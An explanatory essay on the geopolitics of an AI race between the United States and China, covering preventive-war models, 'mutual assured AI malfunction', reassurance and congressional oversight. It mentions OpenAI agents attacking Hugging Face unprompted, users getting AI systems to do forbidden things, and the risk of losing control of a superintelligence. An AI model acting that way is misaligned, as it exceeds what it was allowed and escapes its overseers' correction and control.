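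But Chinese leaders may well have more doubts than American leaders. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If Chinese leaders thought each had a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, and attacking wouldn't be worthwhile. At 60% each, it would be about 22%, and attacking would be worthwhile. Nobody can measure beliefs that precisely, so we can't use the model to predict whether China would attack. It does suggest that modest changes in what Chinese leaders believe could make a large difference to their decision.

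### What the model leaves out

The 78% figure looks absurd for countries with nuclear weapons. No sane government would accept the destruction of three-quarters of its country to keep a fair share of the rest. The model allows this because it uses the same units for everything and has no separate value for survival.

Adding one could push the result either way. Leaders would need a far better reason to start a war they expected to die in, but if they expected a superintelligent rival to abolish their state, they might accept terrible losses to prevent that. Patell and Guest think some could consider the risk of nuclear war justified in that case.

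Nuclear weapons also limit how far the declining state's position can fall. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues thirty years later, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, so a country with well-protected nuclear forces could still refuse demands that threatened its vital interests. In the model, this means q doesn't drop to 5%. If it drops from 50% to just 40%, attacking is worthwhile only when the war destroys less than about 29% of the prize, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify either intensive arms racing or an attack.

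He also warns against assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government trustworthy with such powers. Anyone who argues on these grounds for attacking China's data centres would therefore also have to support closing America's.

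Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI improves the attacker's chances. He worries more about an intense crisis in which either side might attack pre-emptively because it fears the other will go first. A country that had lost confidence in its submarines might also protect itself in ways that create new dangers, such as hiding nuclear weapons abroad or programming missiles to need no further contact after launch.

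In the model, the declining state can choose only war or acceptance, but China has other options. Mueller suggests it might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and then put the technology to use more effectively. Ding and Dafoe's work on how technologies spread suggests this could be a sensible strategy. A Chinese government pursuing it would want American research to continue so that its spies could steal it. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

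But private ownership may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

### What governments did about nuclear programmes

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States faced a choice close to the one in the model, because a war with the Soviet Union would have been easier before the monopoly ended than after. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

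American officials seriously debated preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it. NSC-68, a secret strategy review completed in April 1950, describes such a war as generally unacceptable to Americans. It also estimates that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Eurasia. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned his speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, for boasting to a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week.

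President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the United States had a duty to start a war before the balance of power got worse, but he decided against it. Ten years later, President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers ruled out an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

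These cases count against any simple prediction that a declining power will attack. Moral objections clearly mattered, but so did doubt that an attack would work. In the model's terms, American leaders thought p was lower and c higher than advocates of an attack claimed.

Governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries. In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had already fought the other country, if their foreign-policy interests were very different, or if the other country was highly autocratic.

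The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about Taiwan, and China is highly autocratic, so on these measures an American attack on Chinese AI might look more likely than most. But nuclear programmes are an imperfect guide, because most of the attacks carried out against them hit countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and many came during wars that had already started. Iraq did fire missiles at the area around Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel already had the bomb, but Iraq was by then under heavy bombardment and had much less to lose.

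Attacks have also often failed to end the programmes they targeted. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in a single air raid in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, found in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the raid pushed Iraq into a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

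A larger American campaign against Iran followed in 2026. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, one American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The admiral in charge said his forces were using AI tools to process data and that humans made the final decisions about targets. The United States has not disclosed whether those tools had any part in the school strike.

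The Iranian case shows that governments still carry out preventive attacks and may need to repeat them. It is a much weaker guide to a strike on China or the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and its conventional forces could not stop the attackers or do comparable damage in return. AI research would probably also recover faster than uranium enrichment, because a company can restart from a backup copy of its model if it can find enough working chips elsewhere.

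### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A worried government could sabotage a rival's AI project, a much smaller step than starting a war. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Scale AI founder Wang describe a system of deterrence based on this threat. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states would not make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil training runs to missile strikes on data centres.

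Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have a reason to act whether a state's superintelligence project succeeded or failed. If the state controlled the superintelligence, it could threaten their survival, and if it lost control, everyone could be in danger. Because sabotage is relatively easy, they say, the leading AI powers are already in a situation of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

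Sabotage can be valuable even if it only delays a rival. In the model, if war destroys 20% of the prize, the declining state can secure 40% of the prize each year before its odds collapse and 4% each year afterwards, so a one-year delay is worth about 36% of a year's prize. A state might lose very little by comparison in launching a cyberattack, as long as the victim didn't retaliate.

Nuclear deterrence has a big advantage over MAIM, because a missile attack is unmistakable. A state threatening sabotage has to judge what an unfinished research project will lead to. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

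*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects Chinese spies to be able to follow technical developments inside American AI projects, because American security probably won't be good enough to keep them out. But it also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence, so they might receive accurate reports of a breakthrough and dismiss them.

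Hendrycks and colleagues propose transparency into data centres as part of the answer. This would help reveal how many chips a project has, but it would reveal less about how good its algorithms are, which could be decisive in a sudden acceleration. Tighter security at AI companies, which they recommend to stop terrorists from stealing models, would also make it harder for rival governments to see what those companies were doing.

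Even with perfect information, a government would need to know when to act, and according to the RAND essay there is no obvious threshold. Fully automated AI research is a natural candidate, but it is unlikely to arrive all at once. A foreign government could not tell from Anthropic's figure of 26% for research led by Claude whether to worry at 50% or at 90%.

Mueller describes a familiar problem with explicit lines. An explicit line makes the threat more believable, but it also lets the rival know exactly how far it can safely go. A vague line might make the rival more cautious, but the rival might also cross it without knowing.

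Hendrycks and colleagues classify setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects as "wicked problems", which have no clear-cut solution and need constant adjustment. They recommend that governments communicate in advance how they would escalate. That would help most if the two sides already agreed on what counted as a bid for dominance, but they are likely to dispute this.

Dispersed computing makes the threat harder to carry out. The RAND essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a saboteur might not need to hit them all. An attack that delayed the leading American projects by seven months, China's average lag, could let China catch up, at least for a while.

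But the attack would have to delay several companies at once. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June 2026, so spoiling one company's training run would leave the other with a model about as good. Mueller notes that making the American AI industry vulnerable enough for MAIM to work would be physically difficult, because so much of it is redundant, and politically difficult, because several private companies own it.

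Cyberattacks could reach many sites without missiles, but they are poorly suited to deterrence. A government can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, the other side will fix it. Covert attacks are also hard to deter, because the attacker may hope to go unidentified. Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve very much, so an attacker may have to risk being identified to do serious damage.

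Sabotage may also be hard to deter by threatening retaliation. The obvious response to an attack on a data centre is to attack one of the saboteur's data centres. Mueller and two RAND colleagues point out that a state losing the race might gladly accept that exchange, because the data centre it lost would be less valuable than the one it destroyed. The victim would have to threaten something worse, which could lead to a larger war.

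The location of data centres shows how hard it is to control this escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build them far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. That would make a strike easier to contain and therefore easier to order. Mueller mentions that a state can instead strengthen its threat of retaliation by placing likely targets near civilians, so that any attack looks certain to escalate. A state that expects to be ahead has little reason to choose a remote site, unless it wants to reassure its rival by leaving itself exposed.

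In a later article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM by arguing that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building that trust. Distrust can explain why a government would want to sabotage a rival, but it doesn't make the sabotage more likely to work or easier to contain. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might try than as a description of a stable balance.

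Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose discouraging sabotage through a strategy called "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Enemies would have less reason to attack a country that could absorb the attack and keep working, and that country would have less reason to panic if a rival got to AGI first. The strategy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on everyone's AI projects staying easy to disrupt.

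### Why a major war may still be unlikely

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examines preventive attack and five other ways AI could lead to war. According to RAND's summary, the paper considers whether AI might tempt a newly powerful state into aggression or frighten its rivals into a preventive war. It also considers whether AI might make war seem to require little sacrifice, or cause so much unemployment and unrest that leaders look for a foreign enemy to blame. The last two possibilities are that AI weapons might act in ways nobody intended and that AI advisers might give leaders false or overly hawkish advice.

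The four researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures give governments a chance to catch mistakes.

The historical record supports the argument that nuclear powers are unlikely to wage preventive war on each other, but that record is short and includes no case in which one country expected another to gain a permanent advantage over everybody within a few years. The argument also depends on nuclear deterrence, so it would be much weaker if AI made disarming strikes practical.

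*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) likewise finds that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. It adds that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The leader could have as much reason to attack as the laggard, though most discussion of MAIM concerns the laggard.

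The model helps to explain why. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning a war now and expects this to fall to 50% once its rival catches up. With d still at 0.9, it attacks if the war would destroy less than about 78% of the prize, which is almost the same threshold as for the frightened laggard in the earlier example. The leader would probably also expect less damage, because it would attack with better weapons.

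A state might wrongly expect AI to bring it a quick victory. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often start wars because a new technology has convinced them that they can win quickly. Germany expected a rapid victory over France in 1914 partly because of its railways and industry. In 2003, American leaders hoped that precision weapons would make the invasion of Iraq easy. They soon overthrew Saddam Hussein, but the war lasted for years. AI could encourage the same mistake by seeming to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders in the first hours of a war. The United States may have refrained from attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s partly because officials doubted that atomic bombs would win the war.

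Mistakes by AI systems could start a crisis even if no one plans to attack, and the systems need not be superintelligent. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. An unnamed source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war", though this is only one person's judgement.

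*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could worsen a nuclear crisis by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had time to wonder why the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He correctly decided that the warning on his screen was false. Human oversight of this kind works only if the person has a few minutes to think and a reason to doubt the machine.

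Leaders who expect powerful AI to arrive soon may have less patience for such doubts. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses a retitled version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Briefing governments on how much the technology could change the world might therefore increase the danger, though Clark admits that keeping them uninformed sounds crazy. An American president has already announced that whoever wins AI wins, so keeping governments uninformed may no longer be possible.

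## Should a democracy race, and can it reassure its rivals?

People who want the United States to race for powerful AI usually accept that a race is dangerous, but they think losing one would be worse. If somebody is going to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they would rather it were a group of democracies than the Chinese Communist Party.

### The case for a democratic lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He also expects China to be a formidable competitor once its government commits itself. Amadori and colleagues quote his plan for the end of the race, which is more conciliatory than his title suggests. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, Washington would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and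 would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner thinks China would agree because it would know it couldn't win.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar that year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, use it to achieve "robust military superiority", and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

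Both plans stem from the fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent and spread it abroad. A democracy that won the race would at least start with courts, elections and a free press, which might correct its mistakes.

This argument can work even if a Chinese superintelligence is fairly unlikely. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think that losing control and being at China's mercy would be equally disastrous, building it looks like the smaller risk.

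Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

### From winning to pacing

Amodei's position changed over the next two years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he still wanted democracies to stay ahead but set limits on what they could do with AI. He argued that they should use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own citizens.

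Amodei also gave a new reason for wanting a lead. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026), he argued that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully. But he called AI "such a glittering prize" that people would find it very hard to hold back. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, agreed with him about chips but called his essay's hostile framing unhelpful. Thezvi concluded that Amodei had essentially reaffirmed his commitment to racing.

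By September Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

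Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make AI systems more reliable. But he doesn't want China to use that time to catch up. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he supports, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a new model on the outputs of someone else's model).

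In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to use their lead to prevail over autocracies. He now wants them to give up some of it for safety, but the lead may be too small. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so if American companies slowed down enough to lose a year, China could overtake them. That might not happen if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them down too. Otherwise, the plan works only if the lead grows or China also slows down.

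It would be hard for a democracy to stay ahead of its rivals and also reassure them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger, and suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose. The early reactions gave him some support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. It also reports that President Trump refused to slow down.

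Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company would benefit commercially from a ban on selling advanced chips to its Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

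### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. They argue that a race would then carry three dangers.

The first is preventive war, the subject of the last section. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without seriously risking such a war. China might not realise what is at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese competitor. The United States might keep its progress secret, but an effort that needs enormous data centres and thousands of workers is hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race. That would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

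Spying creates a further problem for the leader. If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the United States may spend a fortune and gain little or no lead, but if they can't, China may decide that an attack is its only option. Amodei's proposals face this problem because they call for both a larger lead and better protection against theft. A larger lead gives American researchers more time to be careful, but it also makes the United States more threatening to China.

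The danger of losing control is harder to assess. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to check whether existing safety methods still worked. Competition would also draw money and researchers away from safety. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

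The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the United States could win the race, keep control of its AI and still lose its democracy. A system that gave the country a decisive advantage over China would give whoever ran it a similar advantage over everyone else in the country. Its controllers might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. They could use it to carry out a coup, for instance, so democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race would make this more likely because the government would build the system quickly and secretly, giving the public little chance to influence how it worked.

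A country would have to get past all three dangers to win the kind of victory that Aschenbrenner and Amodei described in 2024. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, given that it had got past those before it, its overall chance would be about 51%. The risk of war alone could make racing the riskier choice. In the earlier example, building superintelligence carried a 10% risk and leaving it to China carried 20%. If racing also brought a 15% chance of a disastrous war, its total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%.

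The argument is strongest against people who are confident that superintelligence will be decisive, and weaker against those who think this is unlikely and want better AI mainly for the economy or ordinary defence. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That distinction is harder to draw than it was in 2024, because companies now use their commercial models to help build the next ones. A government that funds AI for ordinary purposes may therefore end up in the race anyway.

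A more basic reply is that a 51% chance of a good outcome is better than near-certain defeat. To answer it, Katzke and Futerman have to show that both countries could choose not to race.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Advocates of racing often assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead. In their example, two states each choose between racing and restraining themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one of them races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The table in their paper matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

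Racing is then the better choice only against a rival that races. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better if

10p > 1 + p,

which means that p has to be more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because each side would need only modest confidence in the other.

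This result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back before restraint became the better choice. If racing alone were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about the payoff from racing alone. He expects a lone winner to be able to dictate a safe and prosperous peace. Katzke and Futerman think that even a lone racer would probably face an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

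The payoff for restraining oneself while the other side races matters just as much. Katzke and Futerman set it at zero, only slightly below the payoff when both race. But they also assume that governments regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the payoff for restraining alone were −50 and the others stayed the same, a state should restrain itself only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race between superpowers would be almost as bad. If the payoff when both race were −45, the required confidence would drop to about 38%. That is still much higher than one in nine, so inspections would have to be much better than their example suggests.

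When one country is ahead, the two are also unlikely to face the same payoffs. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. Under some conditions in the model, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The article argues that Amodei is worried about this case but has picked the wrong remedy. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it starts to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and a shortage of chips doesn't have that effect. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing could do more good than another round of export controls.

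Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections tend to reveal either too little to prove that a state is complying or so much that they endanger its security. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements are easiest when a technology's military and civilian versions look different and a country hasn't yet built it into its economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would fit this description well. It would need huge data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

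Changes in the technology have weakened this argument. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei has suggested the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for limiting self-improvement, but SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. The nuclear powers that signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Governments might similarly be able to limit the size of data centres but not what happens inside them. Evaluators inside AI companies could see more, but American companies would presumably refuse to admit Chinese ones, so China would have to trust the evaluators those companies had admitted.

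### Promising not to use it

If the race can't be stopped, the United States could try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival if it won. Aschenbrenner's deal requires such a promise, since China would give up its own programme in return for American assurances. Patell and Guest examine how a country could make the promise believable.

They reply to the objection that this would help America's enemies. They say the purpose is to protect Americans from a war that would be terrible even if they won it. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to fight and win.

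Patell and Guest give two reasons why rivals might not believe the promise. First, the balance of power may shift, so that a penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. Second, US intentions may change because a new president takes office or its leaders change their minds.

They put the second problem in a simple formula. Suppose a rival trusts the current government completely but thinks there is a probability p that it will turn aggressive once it has the advantage. If war now would cost the rival c, and being dominated later would cost it V, it holds back only if

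p ≤ c/V.

If a rival considers domination five times as bad as war, a 20% chance that the democracy will later change its mind and dominate it is enough to make an attack worthwhile. American presidents serve at most two full terms, and new presidents don't always keep their predecessors' promises. The United States joined a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and withdrew in 2018, after a change of president.

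A state normally proves its good intentions by doing something a dishonest state would be unwilling to do. Spending a lot of money isn't enough here, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to look harmless. It would gain even more than a peaceful government from not being attacked, since it would be planning to dominate everyone afterwards.

A better signal would seriously harm the country only if it broke its word. A public promise works somewhat like this, because breaking it damages the country's reputation. But a country that dominates the world may not care much about its reputation. Patell and Guest therefore consider putting something valuable in other people's hands. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy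 the chips. However, this would deter a government that wanted world domination only if it considered losing the chips worse than giving up that goal, and it might try to take the chips back by force.

The most ambitious option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which would make domination impossible rather than just less attractive. AI companies might train their systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Engineers might build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or missiles that shut down when they cross into a rival's airspace.

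Nobody knows how to make these guarantees reliable. Users still get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden, and a rival would need to know that no unrestricted system existed in a secret data centre. The guarantee would also have to cover the first system's inventions and every later system it helped to build. An AI that refused to design weapons could still discover something that people turned into a weapon. If engineers found a way to make an AI's principles permanent, somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent, and nobody could correct an honest mistake.

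Patell and Guest accept that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it aggressively. They are more hopeful about reassuring real governments, which are unsure of both. A rival may also expect to catch up in a few years, in which case a promise of restraint doesn't have to last forever. Since modest changes in a rival's beliefs could decide whether it attacks, several weak signals together might be enough to prevent an attack. These signals would probably do more good before the United States was far ahead, because it would gain more by breaking its promise as its lead grew.

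### Why checks at home matter abroad

No one can hold an all-powerful ruler to a promise. "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989), by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, argues that this made it hard for English kings to borrow. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the government's finances and could make it repay its debts. By 1697 those debts had grown from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. Lenders were willing to trust a weaker king with more money, though historians still argue about how much of the increase was due to the new constitution, because the country was also fighting an expensive war.

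A foreign government has a similar interest in whether an American president can start a war alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to report to it within 48 hours and normally to stop within 60 days. Presidents have avoided these limits by arguing that they didn't apply to particular strikes. Patell and Guest mention the air strikes on Libya in 2011, which the Obama administration said did not amount to "hostilities", and those on Syria in 2018, which the Justice Department said did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. In 2025 the Trump administration also said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

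Libya is an especially discouraging precedent for anyone weighing an American promise of restraint. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, the United States joined the air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya had been wrong to disarm. A vote in Congress might not have prevented the campaign, and Western governments had serious humanitarian reasons for it. But one president's assurances did not bind his successor, who did not need Congress's permission to act against Gaddafi.

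AI could make these loopholes much larger. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a proposed replacement for the War Powers Resolution, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled first strike might take less than a week and involve no human troops. A president could also order the strike as a covert action. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees of covert actions, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and can sometimes delay telling even them. Most of Congress might not find out until the attack was over.

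Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require consultation before any first strike, close some of the exceptions for covert action, and insist on fuller reports about secret weapons programmes that use powerful AI. These reforms would help reassure rivals because more people would have to agree before the United States broke its word, and some of them would probably leak the plan, resign or vote no. The reforms would also make it harder for a later president with different intentions to change the country's policy alone, so they would address rivals' worries about shifting intentions better than speeches could.

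Domestic checks on a president can only partly reassure a rival. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the country gains from it. Congress is sometimes more hostile to China than the president. Reforms might even alarm Beijing by suggesting Washington had a new weapon worth regulating. But without such checks, a rival has to rely on the character of one leader and every successor.

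This connects Katzke and Futerman's third danger to their first. If a race concentrates power in the White House or in a single AI project, it removes the people who could hold the United States to its promises. China would then have more reason to fear an American victory. A government that cuts Congress out to win faster therefore makes a preventive attack more attractive.

### The talks with China

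The United States and China have started to discuss some of this. In September 2026, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the American name for the talks was the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference may be only diplomatic, but it leaves open whether Beijing thinks it is discussing superintelligence or AI in general.

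Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay. It could be useful if something like the attack on Hugging Face happened to a Chinese target. Beijing might mistake a swarm of American agents for a deliberate attack, and American officials could call quickly to explain that a test had gone wrong, though this would help only if Chinese officials believed them. The hotline is a small step compared with Amodei's own plan for working with China, which has four levels, according to The New Indian Express, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. A hotline deals with accidents, but China worries more about what the United States would do after winning the race. Reassurance about that would have to come from Congress as well as the president.

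## How does a race weaken oversight?

Congress can hold a president to a promise only if it knows what the government is doing and has time to object. A race can deprive Congress of both long before anyone wins. Officials keep more information secret because a rival might learn it. They decide faster, often on the president's authority alone, and they come to depend on the few companies that can build what they want. These changes can be reasonable when the danger is real, but they may be hard to reverse. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a democracy trying to reverse them.

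### A project hidden from Congress

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but most members of Congress first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima. The War Department paid for the early work out of budget lines with vague names. When it needed more money in 1944, War Secretary Henry Stimson told three House leaders and later four senators about the project, and they helped get the money approved without debate.

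In 1943, a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman nearly discovered the atomic bomb project. The committee was investigating waste in war production and had started asking about some enormous, unexplained factories. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave them alone, and he agreed. Truman didn't get a full briefing on the bomb until almost two weeks after he became president.

The Manhattan Project had good reason for secrecy, since Germany might have been building a bomb too. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Los Alamos laboratory, so Stalin's government knew far more about the bomb than nearly all of Congress did. If Chinese spies can follow what happens inside American AI projects, as some analysts expect, secrecy could again leave Congress knowing less than a rival government.

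### The fight over the atom

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, to govern atomic energy in peacetime. It proposed a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving military officers to fill any of these posts, and set heavy penalties for security violations. May's committee at first held only one day of hearings.

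Scientists from the project, who could now speak in public, objected to the military's role and to the secrecy. Their lobbying of Congress led Truman to drop his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that required civilian commissioners. Two months later, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the Army's position, and Congress added tighter secrecy rules and a committee of officers to advise the commission. Truman signed the amended bill on 1 August 1946.

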